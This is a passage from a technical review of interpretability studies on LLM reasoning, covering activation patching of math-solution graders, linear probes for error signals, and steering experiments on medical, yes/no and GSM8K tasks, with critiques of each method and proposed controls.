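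A grader can therefore reject a patched solution because the answer differs from the grader's own or because it differs from a number in the student's reasoning. Only the first reason supports the idea that models evaluate solutions by solving the problem. To separate the two, researchers could change every mention of the answer, so that Henry rides 26 miles and the answer is 26. A grader that only compares numbers in the solution would accept this version, while one that compares the answer with its own would still reject it.

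### What a single-layer patch changes

Patching a single layer doesn't recreate the edited text, but it also affects the layers after it. Suppose researchers replace the answer's activations after layer 16 with those from a run where the text says 26 instead of 25. Everything before the answer is the same in both runs, so layers 17 and above process the answer tokens as they would if the text said 26. Later tokens attend to the activations for 25 in layers 1 to 16, and to those for 26 in the layers above.

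Patching the initial vectors is the same as replacing tokens in the text. Patching after the last layer has no effect on later tokens, because no layer remains to carry the change to them. The flip rate should therefore start at the token-replacement rate and fall to zero, probably gradually. Sun and colleagues patched each layer of GPT-oss-20B separately and found high flip rates in the early layers, which they attribute to the similarity with token replacement.

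They also found what they call reasonably high flip rates in layers where the probe was accurate, and infer that the representations there are causally relevant to the verdict as well as informative about validity. But one would expect a moderate flip rate halfway down a gradual decline if later tokens were still attending to the number. It would be more interesting if the rate rose again around the layers where the probe works best.

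The patch and the probe also involve different tokens. The researchers patched the answer in the student's solution, but chose the layer using probes on the grader's chain of thought. They never replaced the activations those probes read, although the patch could affect them indirectly. The static probe reads the solution's last token, which may belong to the answer. Even at that token, the patch replaces the whole activation, including the part that distinguishes 26 from 25. Both activations also come from solutions with the same flaw.

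A single-layer flip therefore shows that the model still uses information from the answer position in the layers above. In the Qwen models, the single-layer rate is more than half of the all-layer rate, so much of the answer's influence comes from later layers. In GPT-oss-20B, it is about a quarter of the all-layer rate. Neither result shows that the verdict depends on the signal that the validity probe reads.

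Choosing a layer by probe accuracy is also risky, because information can be easiest to decode in a layer where changing it has little effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the expertise of someone it is talking to. The model played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research, in roles ranging from high-school student to professor. Neither speaker stated their credentials, so the model had to infer the other's expertise from how they wrote.

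Just before the model's next turn, a linear probe identified which of four levels of expertise the partner had with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80. Accuracy fell to near chance, 25%, by layer 40. The researchers then took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. They measured how much of the difference reached the last layer using

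E = (p(patched) − p(target)) / (p(source) − p(target)),

where p is the probability that a probe on the last layer assigns to the source conversation's level of expertise. If p is 0.1 in the target run, 0.9 in the source run and 0.5 after patching, then E is 0.5.

At layer 8, where the probe was most accurate, E was only 0.01. It reached 0.86 at layer 36 and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40. Patching late layers also replaced about a third of the five most probable next tokens, while patching layer 8 hardly changed them. A researcher who patched only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the inferred expertise didn't matter.

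Part of this rise comes from the experiment's design. A patch at the last layer has an effect of about 1 by construction, and one just below it passes through few later layers. A patch at layer 8 passes through many more, where the model can attend to the partner's original messages again and overwrite the inserted difference. The model may therefore still use what its early layers compute about expertise, even though patching them has a low effect. Okamoto and Sarti also tested only one model on a small set of conversations.

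The layer with the largest effect also depends on which token researchers patch. Okamoto and Sarti changed the activation from which the model was about to produce its next token, so the effect grew with depth. Sun and colleagues changed the answer, which the model still had to use when processing later tokens, so the effect should shrink with depth. Neither pattern alone is enough to locate where a model judges validity.

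### Comparisons that would test for the bias

The most useful missing control is the same patch on Group A, the sound solutions that the model accepts. These contain no flaw for the model to excuse, so their flip rate measures how often it notices a wrong final number. Call this rate d. If a right answer was also protecting flaws in Group B, some of those solutions should flip even when the model misses the wrong number. With r as the chance of this happening, the flip rate in Group B is

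d + (1 − d) · r.

If GPT-oss-20B flipped on 55% of the Group A solutions, the bias would explain almost none of its 55.6% flip rate on Group B. If it flipped on only 40% of Group A, r would be (0.556 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 26%. This estimate assumes that a wrong final number is equally easy to notice in both groups, which may not be true because a sound solution contains the correct calculation, making the contradiction clearer.

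A second comparison would insert the correct answer into IAIR solutions to test whether it can make a model accept reasoning it would otherwise reject. The solutions that Gemini wrote for IAIR are more useful here than the N + 1 versions of Group B, because they contain errors of their own. Patching all layers of the N + 1 versions would be pointless, because it would just restore the original solutions, which the model is known to accept.

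The solution with the false line 18,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 then divides by 6 and answers 2,000, when the right answer is 2,500. Changing only the final number to 2,500 leaves the false subtraction in place and makes the answer contradict the previous line. If a model that rejected the original accepted this version, the correct answer would have outweighed an obvious error. Patching all layers amounts to editing the text, so researchers could run this test on closed models too.

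Researchers could also patch the flawed step itself and leave the answer alone. This is difficult with VAIR's flaws, because removing or shuffling lines stops the sound and flawed solutions from matching token for token. Changing a number instead would work better. The sound version of Henry's solution could contain "40 − 15 = 25" and the flawed version "40 − 16 = 25", with "Answer: 25" at the end of both. Patching the activations of 16 into the sound version would show how much the verdict depends on that step.

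Researchers could then compare the flip rate with the rate for changing the final 25 to 26 in the same sound solution. Each patch makes one number wrong by one and creates a contradiction that a careful reader can find. If the verdict flipped much more often for the answer than for the step, the grader would be giving the answer more weight, and disagreement about whether a missing line counts as a flaw could not explain the difference.

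## Interventions on the error signal

If a model uses the error signal that probes detect in its activations, changing that signal should change what the model writes next, and removing it might even repair the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the error signal in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but none clearly improved the models' answers. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal.

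### Steering, selection and revision

To steer the models, Yuan and colleagues scaled the probe's weights to a vector ŵ of length 1 and removed a multiple of each activation's component along it:

h′ = h − α (h·ŵ) ŵ.

Setting α = 1 removes the component, α = 2 reverses its sign without changing its size, and α = 8 reverses its sign and makes it seven times as large. The 3B model's accuracy was 53% without steering, 55% to 56% for values of α up to 5, and 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy was 60% without steering and highest at α = 8, where it reached 64%. If this test used 200 problems, like the main evaluation, the four-point gain is eight more correct answers.

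The steering may also have failed to target the error signal. Suppose right solutions average 10 along ŵ and wrong ones average 12. Moving wrong solutions to the average for right ones requires a shift of −2, but α = 0.5 moves wrong solutions from 12 to 6 and right ones from 10 to 5. Rescaling the activations to mean zero would avoid this. Yuan and colleagues did that when they trained the probe, but the simplified code they published steers the raw activations.

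A probe's weights can also give a poor steering direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the median cosine similarity between the probes' weights and the direction in which the two classes differ was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A classifier may give weight to a dimension only because it cancels noise in another. Yuan and colleagues don't report their probe's output after steering, which would have shown whether the edit reached its target.

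Two of their other tests don't change the activations. In one, the model wrote several solutions to each problem and the researchers kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the 3B model was 62% accurate, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The 7B model's figures, in the same order, were 70%, 72% and 75%. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about nine in ten problems, so a better selection method could have raised accuracy a lot.

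This failure shows that the probe is a weak diagnostic tool for comparing attempts at the same problem, which is the use that matters here. It is not evidence for or against causation, because a signal with no effect on the model could still identify the best solution.

In the remaining test, the researchers asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. Asking for a revision every time lowered accuracy by three points in both models. Using the reference answers to ask only when a solution was wrong raised it by one point. Revising correct solutions must therefore have lowered accuracy by about four points. The 3B model corrected only about one in 40 of its wrong solutions. Even a perfect error signal could not have made this procedure work much better, because the models' ability to revise their work was the limit.

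### Patching right solutions into wrong ones

Yuan and colleagues call patching the strongest test of causality. They took problems that a model solved only some of the time, stored activations from a correct solution, and inserted them while the model wrote a new solution. They either replaced the model's own activations or blended the stored activations with them. For comparison, they subtracted the error direction on the same problems.

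The paper doesn't give the number of problems, but the percentages are consistent with 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. The table shows the implied number of correct answers in brackets.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% (15) | 33% (5) |
| Full replacement | 35% (8) | 33% (5) |
| Blend with 30% from the right solution | 52% (12) | 20% (3) |
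| Blend with 50% from the right solution | 0% (0) | 7% (1) |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 0.5 | 65% (15) | 47% (7) |
| Error direction subtracted, α = 2 | 61% (14) | 47% (7) |

Blending the original activations evenly with those from the right solution ruined both models' answers. Full replacement did less damage to the 3B model and did not reduce the 7B model's accuracy. If the right solution's activations were harmful in themselves, full replacement should have done at least as much damage as the blend. The blend may have done more damage because averaging activations from two different texts creates a state that no text would produce.

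Full replacement also combines activations from two different texts. Two solutions to the same problem differ in wording and length, so the fortieth token might be a digit in one and the word "Step" in the other. Nearly everything can differ here, whereas Sun and colleagues changed 25 to 26 in VAIR solutions and kept the rest of the text the same. Inserting the activations may therefore break the computation for reasons unrelated to the error. Patching between two correct solutions to the same problem would measure this damage. If accuracy fell as far, the drop in the table would not be evidence about the error signal.

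It would be better still to transfer only the part of the activation that the probe reads:

h′ = h + ((h_right − h)·ŵ) ŵ.

This gives the activation the right solution's value along ŵ and leaves the rest alone.

Subtracting the error direction comes closest to such a test, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Yuan and colleagues don't discuss this result, and they summarize the table by calling the error direction "not a causal lever". The gain is probably two answers out of 15, which could easily be chance. But a test this small could also miss a large benefit, so it can't support their conclusion either.

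All four tests measured only whether the models got more answers right, which is another reason not to infer that the signal isn't causal. An error signal could still affect a model's stated confidence, or whether it goes back to check a step. Yuan and colleagues had already asked the models to rate their confidence, so they could have tested whether steering changed those ratings.

### Failures in medical questions

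*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), a much larger study, also found that steering did not correct errors. Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times each, and classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. The definition also required more than 200 tokens of reasoning, but nearly all wrong attempts were that long. The label therefore identifies unreliable answers but doesn't show that too much thinking caused them.

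A probe distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common label. It detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering, mostly on 1,273 test questions. "Fixed" means the vectors came from the training data and weren't computed for each question. None reliably improved accuracy. The table gives the change in percentage points for a typical version and several other interventions.

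| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering against the detected kind of failure | −0.2 |
| Steering from "wrong" towards "right" in general | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erasing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| A learned non-linear edit | +2.8 |
| Choosing among ten answers with a probe | +5.3 |
| Majority vote among ten answers | +7.4 |

The 95% confidence interval for the −0.2 effect runs from −2.8 to +2.4, so a large benefit is unlikely. In a control experiment, the same code steered whether the model refused requests, which rules out a simple bug.

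In the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers. The changes were more often for the worse, and the model increasingly favoured one answer option.

Erasing the overthinking direction corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct answers wrong. Erasing random directions had almost no effect on average, so the model seems to use something this direction carries. Liu favors the explanation that the error signal shares its direction with computation needed for the task, so removing one damages the other. Liu acknowledges that the model may instead need the direction itself to reason correctly. Under either explanation, "diagnostic, not causal" doesn't describe this direction well.

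A probe trained to tell right from wrong answers was still useful for deciding when the model should abstain. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five measures of the model's uncertainty. When the model abstained on the 40% of questions with the lowest probe scores, its accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Asking the model for its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Measuring agreement among ten answers gave an AUROC of 0.804 but took ten times the compute.

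### Steering towards an answer

Steering looks much more powerful in the work of Cox and colleagues. They could often predict a model's yes-or-no answer before it began its chain of thought. To steer the model, they took the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" at that point and added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model then wrote. They tested this on questions the model had answered correctly, always pushing towards the wrong answer.

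*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a summary of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that steering flipped over 50% of answers. The fuller paper reports only that steering "often" flips answers. A 50% rate alone isn't impressive, because a model reduced to guessing between "yes" and "no" would also change half of its answers. Random directions of the same size approached that rate when the researchers steered strongly. The better evidence is that the answer direction flipped more answers than random directions did in every combination of model and task in the main experiment, and the gap was largest in the larger models.

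Steered models sometimes supported the new answer with a false premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One model, asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw and steered towards "yes", wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the model's premises were true but the steered answer didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

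They argue that such texts show a model reasoning towards a conclusion rather than breaking down. But in a sample of 200 steered responses, their automated judge labelled 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Some of these are incoherent, so breakdown accounts for part of the effect.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have directly pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering just before the final answer, which would test whether it changes the answer through the reasoning.

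Cox and colleagues' results differ from Liu's partly because the studies scored steering differently. Cox and colleagues counted changed answers, all of which went from right to wrong, while Liu counted improvements. Liu's steering changed the answers to 38% to 56% of the questions, which Cox and colleagues would have counted as successes. Their own steering improved no answers, so it would have failed completely by Liu's measure. Neither study shows that a fixed vector makes a model reason better.

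The result also didn't extend to GPT-oss-20B, one of the graders in the VAIR experiments. A probe predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that a model trained to reason at length relies more on what it writes than on an answer it forms beforehand.

### Patching a chain of thought into a direct answer

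Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, got models to answer more questions correctly by changing their activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the final number. Llama got 84.6% right with reasoning and 8.7% without, and Qwen got 89.2% with and 19.8% without. The researchers then took the activation of a single token from the chain of thought and inserted it in the same layer at the last token of the prompt that asked for only the number.

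For more than 99% of the problems, at least one such patch produced the right answer, including nearly all the problems where the chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer. This figure partly reflects the number of tries, because a typical chain allowed more than 2,000 different patches. The average patch succeeded less often, but its success rate in Llama was 18% to 33%, depending on the layer, which is still well above 8.7%.

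When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same length, the model still gave the right answer in only 20.7% of cases. The content of the activation therefore matters, but that content may not be information about the solution. A patched Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it wrote just an answer, which is little better than without a patch. The patch may have worked mainly by making the model reason in writing, despite a prompt not to show steps.

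One problem was to work out how long 720 grams of food would last three cats. In its chain of thought, Llama left out the multiplication by three and answered six days. Patching in the activation of "need", an early word in that chain, led the model to work through the problem again and get the right answer, two days. The model could still read the question, so the activation didn't have to contain the solution. Patches from early tokens and verbs were also more successful than patches from the results of calculations, the opposite of what we would expect if patches mainly supplied finished results.

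Patching in activations from a chain of thought about a different problem would test this. If those patches worked as well, they would be transferring a way of responding rather than anything about the cats.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the method to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the activations from Llama's chains of thought and 28% of those from Qwen's gave the right answer when patched. For each question, the researchers averaged the successful activations, subtracted half the average of the unsuccessful ones, and rotated the direct prompt's last activation to point in the resulting direction. This raised accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen, both higher than the models' accuracy with a chain of thought.

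However, sorting the activations into successful and unsuccessful ones requires knowing the right answer. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses from fixed options such as "True" and "False". If the right answer is "True", the successful activations are those that make the model output "True". Their average may do little more than push the model towards that word, in which case the high accuracy would come from the answer key used to sort the activations.

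This explanation fits the three tasks with numerical answers less well. With its direction applied, Llama generated an average of 39 tokens per GSM8K problem, including intermediate calculations. The directions also seem to encode more than a general instruction to reason, because averaging them over all the questions in a task removed the benefit.

### Three targets

These results are easier to understand if we separate three things that an intervention might change. We can see the difference in Qwen2.5-3B's mistake about the farmer's cows, where it multiplied 260 litres a day by 30 to get a weekly total.

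| Target | In the cow problem | What changing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer about to be stated | 7,800 litres | The model gives another answer, whether or not its steps support it |
| Information needed to compute the answer | A week has seven days | The model can calculate 260 × 7 = 1,820 |
| A summary of how well the computation went | "Probably wrong" | The model may hedge, check its work or abstain, but it has no new number to calculate with |

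The experiments by Cox and colleagues fit the first row, particularly the cases where the model's own premises contradicted the steered answer. The syllogism experiments, in which steering reversed both right and wrong validity verdicts, also fit the first row. The patches from chains of thought belong mostly in the second row, if we count whatever starts a written calculation as needed information. A clearer example of the second row is the experiment in which Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues moved a computed sum to a layer where the model could compare it with the number in the text.

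The error signals that Yuan and colleagues and Liu studied seem to belong in the third row. Making the probe read "right" in the cow problem would leave "× 30" in the text. That would explain why a signal can help a model abstain without helping it answer. Liu's results are much stronger evidence for this than those of Yuan and colleagues, whose interventions were either very small or did not test causation.

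Several results are harder to explain. If the overthinking direction were only a summary, erasing it shouldn't have lowered the score by 3.6 points, unless the model uses the summary to check its work or the direction also carries something else. Liu's learned edit, a small neural network, roughly halved the distance between the average activations of overthinking and right responses and raised the score by 2.8 points. Changing a summary shouldn't have that effect. On one task, GPT-oss-20B's early answer was readable but barely steerable. Selection by probe helped in Liu's study but hardly at all in Yuan and colleagues' study, even though their probe had a far higher AUROC. Differences in problem difficulty may have inflated that AUROC, but no one has tested this across the two studies.

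No study has compared all three targets in one model. The experiments also used different layers, tokens and tasks, and flipping a yes-or-no answer is easier than producing the right number. These differences may explain some of the pattern.

To solve the cow problem, a model has to produce the number seven, which a summary of the reasoning can't supply. A model grading Henry's bike trip is supposed to report whether the solution is sound, so its verdict should depend on such a summary. Steering a validity signal might therefore change a grader's verdict, even though steering failed to correct answers.

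If steering flipped the verdict, it might have changed either the grader's assessment of the reasoning or just the word it was about to write. Researchers could distinguish these by asking the steered grader to name any missing step. If it still named 40 − 15 while answering "Correct", the steering would have changed the verdict without removing the information about the flaw.
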